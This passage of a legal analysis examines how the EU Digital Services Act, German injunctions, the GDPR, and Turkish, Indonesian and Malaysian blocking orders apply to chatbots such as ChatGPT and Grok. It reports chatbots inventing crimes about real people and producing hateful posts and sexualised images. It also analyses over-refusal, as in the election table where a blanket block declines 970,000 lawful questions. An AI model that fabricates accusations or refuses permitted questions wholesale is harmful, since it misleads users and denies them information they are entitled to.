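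Two recent cases show how the Commission applies the articles. In November 2026 it published preliminary findings against TikTok, to which the company can still reply. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings concern the repeated recommendation of similar videos, such as those about sadness or body image. The Commission objected to how the recommendation system creates harmful sequences, whether or not the individual videos are harmful.

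The second case concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not properly assessed how severe and probable the risk was, and had neglected tactics scammers used repeatedly, such as fake endorsements by public figures. The risk had remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. So a company can't satisfy Article 34 by describing a risk in general terms and repeating that description every year.

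### Auditors, researchers and fines

Because a company that assesses its own risks has an incentive to understate them, the DSA requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and in the last two cases they recommend changes. The company must either follow the recommendations or explain why not and what it will do instead. It later publishes the audit report and the results of its risk assessment, but may withhold confidential information.

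Auditing a chatbot is harder than auditing a social network's written rules. The legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press that some of a chatbot's content policies exist only at the technical level, not as formulated rules. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot treats questions about religion can read the provider's policy, but would also have to test the chatbot with many such questions, because the policy may not describe what the model learned in training.

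Article 40 gives outside researchers two ways to get data from the service. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks and the company's response. Others, including those at non-profit organisations, can use the service's publicly accessible data. The second route works well for social networks, where many posts are public, but chatbot conversations are normally private, so researchers will probably depend on vetted access to learn what a chatbot tells real users. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

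The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €1.2 billion, far more than any sum in the German cases. The Commission can also order changes and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company ignores such an order. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing binding commitments with the Commission before the final decision.

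### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to these duties. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the 45 million threshold. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson had earlier confirmed that the company's published EU figures include only people who use ChatGPT for search, so its total number of EU users is higher.

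The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web, and concludes that it qualifies as a search engine. The same announcement designates Reddit and Roblox as platforms because they let users disseminate content to the public. ChatGPT fits that definition poorly because it mostly gives its answers to the person who asked.

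Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives another reason for the classification. Platform law rests on safe harbours for other people's content, so the label "platform" might have implied that a model's answers come from third parties. That would have given OpenAI a convenient argument, but probably not a decisive one, because courts look at who produced a particular text, not at the service's label.

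The search engine category also raises difficulties. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the DSA's definition requires a search engine to cover the whole web, at least in principle. ChatGPT can do that, but it also writes poems and answers questions without searching. Before the designation, Barata objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that an elaborated answer is different from a search even if it began with one. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible because many people use chatbots as search engines and the DSA allows results "in any format". He expects other chatbots with similar functions to receive the same classification once they have enough users.

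It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, citing Politico, writes that a request to name the candidates in a local election, for example, should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even if the chatbot gives false information in it. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including such conversations, because Article 34 covers "related systems" and the chat function could count as one. They add that even without this argument, an assessment has to consider how the underlying model selects, ranks and cites sources.

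The broader reading seems better. A user can ask who is standing for election and then whether one of the candidates has a criminal record. ChatGPT may search the web for the first answer and rely on its training for the second, and the user might not notice. If only searches counted, OpenAI could reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often, which would make many answers about current events worse. But a very broad reading would bring poems and computer code under a law on search engines, and a court might find that the Commission had read the definition too broadly.

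The text of the decision might settle some of this, but Mast noted on 2 September that the Commission had not published it. OpenAI could also contest the designation in court. The EU General Court has rejected such challenges by Zalando, Amazon and the pornography site Stripchat. Zalando and Amazon have appealed, and none of those cases was about a chatbot.

The companies must meet the new duties within four months of being notified of the decision, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. News reports disagree about the date. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November 2026 in its summary and four months elsewhere. The general duties for search engines already applied to ChatGPT. Mast points out that missing the January deadline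 would not trigger an automatic penalty, so the Commission would have to act.

### The Grok proceedings

X has been under the DSA's strictest duties since 2023, so the Commission's first major test of a chatbot under the act concerns Grok. The Commission sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, including some about that summer's antisemitic posts, according to its statement on IT-Online. Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025) reports that, after the November post about Auschwitz, a Commission spokesperson called Grok's output "appalling" and said that X had an obligation to act on the risks. X later answered a request for information prompted by the Holocaust denial. The CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* reports that the Commission also ordered X to preserve internal records about Grok.

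The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026, but by then a new scandal had drawn attention away from the antisemitic posts. Users had discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission's announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), focuses on sexualised images, though the longer version on IT-Online mentions the September questions about antisemitic output as background. The announcement gives the images as one example of illegal content, so the Commission could still consider hate speech, but a decision on the images alone would leave the question of hate speech open.

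The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network, and whether it carried out a special assessment before launching functions with a critical impact. A decision on the second question could matter a great deal for chatbots, because their behavior can change faster than a social network's usually does. In July 2025, xAI made Grok much more dangerous with a few lines of instructions. It is uncertain whether such a change is a new "functionality" that requires an assessment in advance. If it is, providers would need some kind of review before they edit a system prompt, at least when the edit loosens a safeguard.

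X seems poorly placed to show that it assessed the risks from Grok. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined X's three annual risk reports and found no mention of Grok. She argues that X had to include it, whether as part of its service or as a related system. In one report, X classified the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

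If the Commission adopts her reasoning, OpenAI will find it harder to keep ordinary chat out of its own assessment. The two cases differ, however, because Grok's replies on X appear within a public platform, while a ChatGPT conversation without search is connected to the search function mainly through a shared model and interface.

The Commission saw no need for immediate measures in January because X kept adjusting its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. This suggests that opening an inquiry can change a product well before any ruling, although X also faced public anger and other regulators at the time. The investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, and the Commission had made no finding against Grok.

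On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for deceptive design, a lack of transparency about advertising, and insufficient data access for researchers. The fine did not concern what Grok wrote, though people sometimes mistake it for a penalty over Grok. X, Musk and xAI Holdings challenged it in the General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. In July the Commission accepted X's proposed measures to correct the breaches, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

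### An example: answers about election candidates

Suppose a member state holds a parliamentary election in spring 2027 and OpenAI has to assess what ChatGPT says about the candidates. Its answers involve at least three of Article 34's risk groups, since they can defame candidates, mislead voters or incite hatred against a candidate's ethnic group. In May 2024 the Commission demanded internal documents from Microsoft about whether hallucinations and other risks from Bing's generative features could mislead voters.

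The assessment would begin with tests in which OpenAI's staff take the official list of candidates and ask the model what voters ask: who is standing, what they have done, and whether they have been in trouble with the law. Staff would repeat each question, because the answers vary, and use every language that voters commonly speak. Candidates who share a name with somebody else deserve special attention, as do local candidates who barely appear in the model's training data.

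Tests for hateful answers need different questions. Staff could ask about candidates from minority groups in neutral language, then in the tone of a hostile thread, the setting in which Grok failed in July 2025. They should also check whether ChatGPT can still report a candidate's own racist remarks, which voters have good reason to know about.

The company would then estimate how often each failure occurs, how many people would see it and whether anyone could correct it in time. A false claim about a conviction is worse two days before the vote than two months before. The estimate should also cover deliberate manipulation, such as a campaign filling obscure websites with accusations for the search tool to find. After the Meta findings, a general remark that hallucinations might affect elections would be inadequate.

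Finally, the company would choose its measures and count how many answers users would lose because of each one. This table uses invented figures for a million questions about candidates in the last month of the campaign.

| Measure | False answers | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40,000 | 0 |
| Use official candidate lists, check for people with the same name, and decline if the sources conflict | 8,000 | 30,000 |
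| Decline every question about a candidate | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The middle option prevents 32,000 false answers and declines 30,000 questions, or about one refusal for each false answer prevented. A complete block would prevent the remaining 8,000 false answers but add 970,000 refusals, about 121 for each additional false answer prevented. Article 35 sets no acceptable ratio, but the complete block would be hard to call proportionate. It is by far the cheapest option to build, though, and a company worried only about defamation suits might well choose it.

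The company should also compare refusals by party, because an average can hide unfairness. A filter trained on abusive language might decline questions about a radical party's candidates more often than questions about their rivals, which could itself affect the election. During the campaign, OpenAI would need a way for candidates to report errors, staff who could respond within hours, and a record of what they changed. The auditors could then check whether the company had carried out these measures and whether they worked.

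### The Online Safety Act and the AI Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also requires services to assess and reduce risks, and the regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For adults, the act concentrates on illegal content, meaning content connected with a criminal offence. This includes stirring up racial hatred but not ordinary defamation, which is a civil wrong. The act also has no general category like the DSA's "civic discourse". Parliament wrote the act for search services and services on which users share content with one another, so a chatbot that did neither could fall outside the version passed in 2023. Grok's public replies on X are more clearly covered. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* notes that Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026, shortly before the Commission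 did. Both investigations were about sexualised images.

The EU's AI Act applies earlier than the DSA, to the model on which a chatbot is built. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whether or not a chatbot built on the model has 45 million users. Mast suggests that the two laws could complement each other, with the AI Act addressing risks in the model and the DSA also covering the service as people use it. To limit duplication, the AI Act's preamble presumes that a model built into a very large platform or search engine meets the corresponding duties if the company manages the risks under the DSA, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The AI Act has no general rule against defamatory or hateful answers, but it bans certain uses outright, and a ban on tools that undress people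 in photographs took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed this new rule more than it needed to enforce the DSA.

### The charge that the DSA exports censorship

The US government sees the DSA as a threat to American speech. In July 2025 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee argued in a staff report that the regulation compels censorship worldwide, because large companies tend to apply one set of rules everywhere. In December the State Department imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. It accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress American viewpoints.

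The Commission rejects the charge. It says that the DSA applies only in the EU, does not require companies to remove lawful content, and protects freedom of expression among other rights. It also says that it applies the same rules to companies from every country. Peers supports this last point by noting that nearly half of the companies on the list of designated services are not American.

The Commission is right that no article requires companies to restrict lawful speech, but a company facing a fine of 6% may do so anyway, because "civic discourse" and "mental well-being" cover a great deal of it. The cases over Grok, TikTok's recommendations and Meta's scam advertisements all concern a company allegedly doing too little. A decision against a provider for refusing too many lawful questions would do more to answer the American objection than another assurance from the Commission.

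Whether the effect reaches Americans depends on how a provider complies. Article 34 concerns risks in the EU, and a provider can set a different filter or system prompt for each country, but training is harder to vary. If OpenAI satisfied the Commission by training its model to be more cautious about election candidates, a voter in Ohio would get that model too, unless the company paid to maintain two versions.

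American law may discourage that shortcut. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws such as the DSA could violate the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Courts have not tested this theory, which may be weak, but it gives providers another reason to meet European duties with filters that operate only in Europe.

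## Court orders that stop a statement or block a chatbot

Under the DSA, a company mostly chooses for itself how to reduce a risk. A court or regulator can also order it to stop one specific thing, which may be as small as a single claim or as large as the whole product. Four kinds of order matter for chatbots, and they differ in what they forbid:

1. Repeating a statement. The Hamburg order against xAI forbids one claim about Campact's funding, and Grok may say anything else about the association.
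2. Keeping inaccurate personal data. A data protection authority can tell a company to correct or erase what its systems hold about a person, even if nobody else has seen it.
3. Showing certain content in a country. A Turkish court did this to about 50 of Grok's posts in July 2025.
4. Offering the service at all. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026.

### How a German injunction works

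A person who wants a German injunction normally starts by sending a warning letter, asking the company to sign a promise not to repeat the statement and to pay a penalty if it does. If the company refuses, a judge can issue a preliminary injunction within weeks. The judge considers whether the statement was unlawful and whether the company might repeat it. One violation is enough for the judge to presume a danger of repetition, and deleting the text does not normally remove that presumption. Fault doesn't matter at this stage, so the company cannot defend itself by showing that nobody on its staff wrote or saw the statement.

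Google faces penalties in Munich of up to €250,000 or six months' detention for each breach. These are the general maximums, and first fines are usually much lower. A court can punish a breach only if the company committed it intentionally or negligently, so a provider that took great care has some defence against the fine, but not against the order itself.

German courts extend an injunction to statements that are *kerngleich*, meaning the same in substance, because a defendant could otherwise evade the ban by changing a word. A recent example is OLG München's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026), a 20 January ruling by Munich's higher regional court on fake social media profiles. Strangers had set up accounts under the plaintiffs' names, and some accounts also gave one plaintiff's photograph, employer or professorship. The plaintiffs reported the profiles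 through the social media company's forms and sent a warning by email on 11 April 2025. The company deactivated the profiles only between 30 April and 6 May, after it received a court order. It then argued that the order covered only the listed web addresses, so a copy of a profile at a new address would fall outside it.

The appeal judges disagreed and held that the company must also remove profiles that are identical or the same in substance, at any address on its services, without waiting for another complaint. They relied on a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, in a case that the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek brought against Facebook. That judgment allows a national court to order a host to remove content equivalent to an unlawful post, as long as differences in wording don't force the host to make an independent assessment. OLG München also endorsed a Frankfurt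 court's practical argument that victims cannot see what people post in closed groups, so only the operator can find every copy.

### Applying the rule to a model that words each answer anew

That last argument fits chatbots well, because their conversations are private too. The rest of the ruling is harder to apply to chatbots, because it concerns a host. It limits independent assessment because EU law forbids courts from making hosts monitor other people's content generally. If a chatbot's answer is the provider's own content, as the regional court held in the AI Overviews case, the provider may not be able to rely on this limit. It might then have to judge for itself whether a new answer repeats a forbidden claim, as newspapers have always had to do with new articles.

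The appeal judges contrasted the platform with a newspaper, which can delete an article and credibly promise the court not to publish it again. The platform could give no such assurance, because its users might create new fake profiles at any time. A chatbot provider is responsible in the way a newspaper is, but its software may generate the claim again in other words, so the provider will find it very hard to convince a court that there is no danger of repetition.

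The rule's limits help providers. An order against the claim that a company committed fraud does not cover a claim that it evaded taxes. A German order against the statement that James Keene is serving a life sentence would probably cover a version that placed him in a prison in another state, but not the description of him as a drug "kingpin". He would need a new order for each new false claim. The plaintiffs in the fake profile case had not asked for a ban on all future fake profiles, and the judges said it was questionable whether they could have got one. An order never to say anything false about a person would be even broader than such a ban.

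A little evidence suggests that a provider can suppress one claim. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports a test after the Campact order in which Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund the association. Grok added that misinformation about this was circulating, but did not mention that it had spread some itself. This was one test of one direct question, and Grok may have found news reports about the injunction.

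### An example: company A and fraud

Suppose a court orders a provider never to say that company A, an online shop, is linked to fraud. Each month 50,000 people ask the chatbot about A, and one answer in a thousand contains the claim, which makes 50 breaches a month. If a filter catches 98% of them, the expected number that remains is

$$50{,}000 \times 0.001 \times (1 - 0.98) = 1.$$

A's lawyers need to find only one breach, even though an engineer might consider one a month a good result. The provider has four main ways to comply.

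| Measure | What it misses | What lawful speech it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the name | Misspellings, brand names, and answers such as "Yes, it's a scam" that never name A | Everything about A, including its address, its prices and accurate criticism, and answers about other firms with the same name |
| Filter on the claim | Hints and unusual wording, such as "many customers never saw their money again" | Denials of the claim, reports about the court case, and the news that A was the *victim* of a fraud |
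| Check against sources | False claims that a web page also makes, and pages about a different company that the software takes for A | True statements that have no accessible source online |
| Retraining | Some answers to unusual questions or in other languages, and claims that the chatbot picks up from a web search | Hard to predict: the model may become vague about A, about similar companies or about fraud in general |

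Only the name filter brings the count close to zero by itself, and it does so by removing about 49,950 lawful answers a month. Losing those answers does the provider little harm, so it has a strong reason to block the name even though the court prohibited only one claim.

A filter on the claim follows the order much more closely, but it has to check the question together with the answer. "Yes" is lawful in reply to "Does A sell shoes?" but breaches the order in reply to "Does A cheat its customers?" The filter also has to distinguish asserting the claim from denying it. The Court of Justice does not require hosts to make this kind of independent assessment, though a current language model can do it reasonably well.

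Of these methods, checking sources removes the smallest amount of lawful speech about A, and it also catches false claims that no court has yet considered. The check would have to be careful, because software that only looked for the word "fraud" on a cited page would have approved the Munich overview, which cited a warning about a different business. Retraining may not stop the statement, and the provider has to test the result again with each new model.

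The best response is probably a source check for all companies plus a narrow claim filter for A. Saved test results would help the provider show that any remaining breach was not negligent. Someone also has to review the filter later. If a court convicts A of fraud in two years, the provider can ask the judges to lift the injunction, but until it does, the chatbot will withhold a fact that A's customers need.

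### Data protection complaints over invented facts

Company A could not use data protection law, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only human beings. People who use the GDPR avoid some of the obstacles in defamation law. Article 5(1)(d) requires a company to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

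Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. According to the complaint that the Vienna data protection group noyb (2025) filed for him with the Norwegian authority, nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But some of the story's details were accurate. He comes from Trondheim, where ChatGPT placed the murders, and he has three sons, with an age gap close to the one in the story.

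An American defamation suit would probably fail at once, since the only known reader was Holmen himself, but the GDPR does not require publication. The complaint seeks an order from the authority that OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model, a restriction on the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and a fine. It is less certain that the GDPR covers invented statements. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, 2026) concludes that whether such a statement is "personal data" depends on if it appears fictional or factual. The story about Holmen plainly appears factual, since it gives his real name, his real town and a precise prison sentence.

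OpenAI's position on corrections has changed. In April 2024, noyb complained in Austria about a wrong date of birth. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI replied it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. Noyb says Holmen received a template answer when he wrote to the company. By May 2026, OpenAI had a tool that keeps a specific detail about a public figure out of ChatGPT's answers while leaving other information available, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, which summarises an investigation by four Canadian regulators. OpenAI also handles correction requests through web search, so that the model can find current information about the person.

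ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to web search. This solution depends on the web containing accurate information about the person. Since March 2025, a search for Holmen's name has turned up reports of his complaint, but most private people have no such coverage. The old conversation also still existed when noyb filed the complaint.

The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had not given everybody an easy and effective way to correct their data and, until recently, had not assessed the accuracy of the personal information in ChatGPT's answers. The federal commissioner considered the case conditionally resolved because of OpenAI's new measures, but British Columbia and Alberta left it unresolved over consent to the use of scraped data. Such measures can be narrow. For example, OpenAI agreed to test whether its models refuse to give the names and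 birth dates of public figures' underage relatives who are not public figures themselves.

Neither European complaint has led to an order. Both went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. noyb had argued that Norway could decide Holmen's case itself because OpenAI's Dublin office was mostly a sales office with no power over the model. In November 2026, twenty months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no new entry since June 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian complaint reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still open late that year.

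Fines have achieved little either. In November 2024 Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million over several breaches around ChatGPT's launch, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. *Establish, Then Escape?* explains that the court held the authority had lost its power to decide once OpenAI had a recognised Irish base. The court did not find that OpenAI had complied with the law. For somebody in Holmen's position, an ordinary injunction from a national court currently looks much faster.

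### Turkey blocks posts

On 9 July 2025 a criminal judge in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts on X. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities justified the block by saying the chatbot had insulted the president, the republic's founder Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Prosecutors applied for the order under Turkey's internet law and cited a threat to public order, according to The Independent's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Despite that headline, Grok itself stayed available. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said the order blocked about 50 posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025).

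The Turkish order was based on Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, which allows blocking to protect national security and public order. That test is far vaguer than whether a statement is false, and nobody had to show that anything Grok wrote about Erdoğan was untrue. xAI was also responding to the "MechaHitler" posts when it cleaned up Grok that week, so the clean-up is weak evidence that the Turkish order changed Grok.

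X can hide listed posts from users in Turkey, but this doesn't stop Grok from writing new ones. That may explain why Turkish authorities later went further than the July order, which the court is not reported to have lifted. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* describes another order against individual posts. Its *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account, citing national security* reports an order under Article 8/A against Grok's entire X account. X had not carried out that order when Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* appeared. Another order covered Grok's output together with 177 news reports, some of them apparently about the business affairs of people close to the government (Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish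 court*). A chatbot that summarises the news can evidently fall under the same restrictions as the news itself.

### Indonesia and Malaysia block the service

Regulators blocked Grok in January 2026 without a court order, over sexualised images rather than defamation or hate speech. The blocks are relevant here because they show what a provider does when it loses a whole market. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Both governments said Grok's controls were not preventing fake pornographic images, particularly of women and minors. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, and RSIS (2026) notes that authorities in the region presented such restrictions as conditional, to last until xAI and X had better safeguards.

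Malaysia's regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding safeguards against content that might break Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act (TechNode Global, 2026). X replied on 7 and 9 January, mainly by describing how users could report images. The regulator considered this inadequate because it did not address risks in the tool's own design, according to the national news agency Bernama. User reporting is the standard remedy for other people's content, so the objection resembles the German courts' reasoning about a company's own content. The communications minister stressed that the restriction applied to Grok and not to the rest of X (Bernama, 2026).

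The Malaysian block lasted 12 days. The regulator lifted it on 23 January, two days after meeting with X, because the company had confirmed that the required safeguards were in place (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026). Indonesia's block lasted about three weeks, until 1 February (The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). To end it, X sent the ministry a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and an incident procedure. The official in charge called the letter "a basis for evaluation" and said the ministry would keep checking and could block Grok again (ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*).

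Both countries publicly justified lifting the block by citing X's own account of its measures, not a test of what Grok would still generate. Other regulators, including the European Commission, were pressing X over the same images that month, so nobody can attribute the improvements to these two blocks alone. The blocks also cut off users who had never asked for an image of anyone.

In a similar case in Italy, the data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ban changed the product far more than a later fine did.

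### Orders beyond the border

National blocks are designed to apply only within one country. A court considering an injunction against a foreign company has to decide whether it has jurisdiction over the company and whether its order applies to what people read abroad.

Courts and regulators have claimed authority over foreign companies. The Munich appeal judges accepted jurisdiction over the social media company and applied German law. In Canada, OpenAI argued that the regulators had no power over what it did before it released ChatGPT there, because it had no office or employees in the country. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) rejects this argument. It holds that a "real and substantial connection" to Canada is enough, and that OpenAI had one because it had already collected Canadians' data to build the product.

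Worldwide orders are more controversial. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results everywhere, because an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the company's sales. A federal judge in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States under Section 230. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, provided the court respects international law. The same court decided in 2019 that EU data protection law does not generally require Google to remove search results outside the EU, but does not forbid a court from ordering it to.

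A German plaintiff would struggle to enforce an injunction in America. The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protects speech as well as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. A German order issued without proof of fault would often fail that test. But a plaintiff may not need an American court if the provider has money or a subsidiary in Europe, or wants to keep doing business there.

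Company A has a good argument for a broad order. A filter for users in Germany does not help if a bank in New York refuses A a loan because of the chatbot's answer. The objection is that every country could claim the same power, so a judge in Ankara could decide what people in Paris may read about Erdoğan. This objection is strongest for insults and opinions, where laws differ most. It is weaker for an invented criminal conviction, which is defamatory almost everywhere, although countries still disagree about who has to prove what.

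As with the DSA, how far an order reaches in practice also depends on how the provider complies. German users can get around a filter for German internet addresses by connecting through another country, and a filter in the chatbot's app doesn't cover deployers that run the same model in their own services. Retraining the model closes both gaps, but it also applies the German judge's decision worldwide.

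## What developers change under legal pressure

Court orders are public, but companies usually don't disclose the engineering changes they make in response. Often there is no order, only a lawyer's letter or a politician's complaint, and days or weeks later the company's chatbot gives a different answer or none. Showing that the law caused the change takes evidence, because developers also edit their products to please customers, avoid embarrassment and stay on good terms with politicians.

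### How to recognise a legal cause

The most common evidence that a legal demand changed a chatbot is that the change came soon after the demand. This timing proves little unless the change is as narrow as the demand, because companies change their chatbots constantly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain five separate announcements about its models for March 2026 alone. A general improvement in accuracy a month after a lawsuit might have happened anyway, but a company is very unlikely to add a filter for one disputed job title by coincidence.

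Letters and court papers are better evidence because the company itself explains what it did. They aren't neutral, though. A German defendant wants the judges to believe that the false statement won't appear again, so it has a reason to present any change as a response to the complaint.

A difference between countries can also suggest that the law caused a chatbot's behaviour. If a chatbot withholds an answer only where a statute forbids it, concern about customers or reputation is an unlikely cause, since embarrassing screenshots cross borders easily. But uniform behaviour doesn't show that the law was irrelevant, because a company may apply a legally motivated change everywhere for simplicity.

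Even with this evidence, legal pressure is hard to separate from other pressures in many cases. When xAI corrected Grok's behavior in July 2025, for example, it faced public outrage, unhappy customers and action by a Turkish court in the same week.

### The clinic's prompt and keyword filter

The clearest and smallest example involves Aesthetify, the cosmetic treatment company in the Hamm case. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked its chatbot three plain questions about whether the company's two managing doctors were medical specialists. The chatbot gave them a different specialist title in each answer. The doctors held none of the three titles, two of which don't exist in Germany.

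A consumer association sent Aesthetify a warning letter on 10 April, with a deadline of 24 April. The company switched the chatbot off immediately and then had it revised in two ways. A new prompt instruction told the model to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* (medical specialist). In case the model ignored this instruction, a keyword filter suppressed the word in its finished answers. On 23 April, the company wrote to the association that the answers had been a regrettable technical mistake and that it had dealt with the problem.

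Evidence that legal pressure caused a change is rarely stronger than this. The change came within days of the letter and targeted the exact word in it, and the company described the change in its correspondence and in court. There is no sign of publicity or political pressure before the letter arrived.

The filter stopped the false answers but also removed true ones. Aesthetify's website had advertised some of its other doctors, a few of whom had since left, as specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. A patient who asks the revised chatbot about one of those doctors will probably get a neutral answer, although an accurate "yes" would be more useful. The Hamm judges stressed that people considering cosmetic surgery have a particularly strong interest in a doctor's qualifications.

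Keyword filters are also easy to get wrong. All three false answers used the plural, *Fachärzte*, which is spelled with an *ä*, so a filter that matched only the singular, *Facharzt*, would have missed them. Aesthetify's filter evidently matched more than the singular.

The company got no legal credit for reprogramming the chatbot. It refused to sign a promise backed by a penalty or to pay the association's costs of €260, and the court ordered it to stop and to pay. The judges even used the repair against it, reasoning that since the company had reprogrammed the chatbot so easily, it must have had control over the answers and could reasonably have taken the same precautions before launch. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, so that defendants aren't afraid to make repairs. The German judgment gives businesses good reason to add such filters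 at launch instead of waiting for a complaint.

### The corrected overview in Munich

Google's response to the Munich publishers was better for readers than showing nothing, because anyone who had heard the rumour would learn from the warning in the later overviews that it was wrong.

It is less certain that the complaint caused the change. According to LG München I, Google told the court that a revision through machine learning had removed the disputed text, and cited this as proof that it had met its duty to check. That is close to an admission, but it could mean either that an employee acted on the complaint or that a routine update happened to change the answer. Overviews also vary from one search to the next. Still, the new text is so specific to the publishers' grievance that the complaint probably contributed to the change.

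The correction did not help Google avoid the order, because the company had not signed a promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would show the old claims again. The accurate replacement therefore helped Google no more than a crude deletion would have, so a company that cares only about avoiding an injunction has no reason to spend more on accuracy.

Google announced no wider change after it lost. In a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), a spokesperson said the overviews are designed to reflect what is already on the web and that the company was reviewing the decision. Google also repeated the argument the court had just rejected, that people can check the answers themselves.

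### Names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would start to answer, then erase the partial answer and display the message "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. The technology site 404 Media got the same error whenever a user's message included the name of either of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, even in the middle of a conversation.

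Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traces the errors to a hard-coded filter, a fixed list of names that software checks outside the model. The names caused no errors when developers used OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other companies build products on them. So the model could still write about these people, and the filter applied only in ChatGPT.

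The table lists the names with what journalists and the people themselves have said about them. It includes Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI, because his name did not trigger the error.

| Name | Known grievance | Known legal demand | Blocked in late 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | ChatGPT described him as imprisoned for bribery, although he had exposed the misconduct | Threat of a defamation suit in 2023 | Yes |
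| Jonathan Turley, law professor | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim | None, but he complained in public | Yes |
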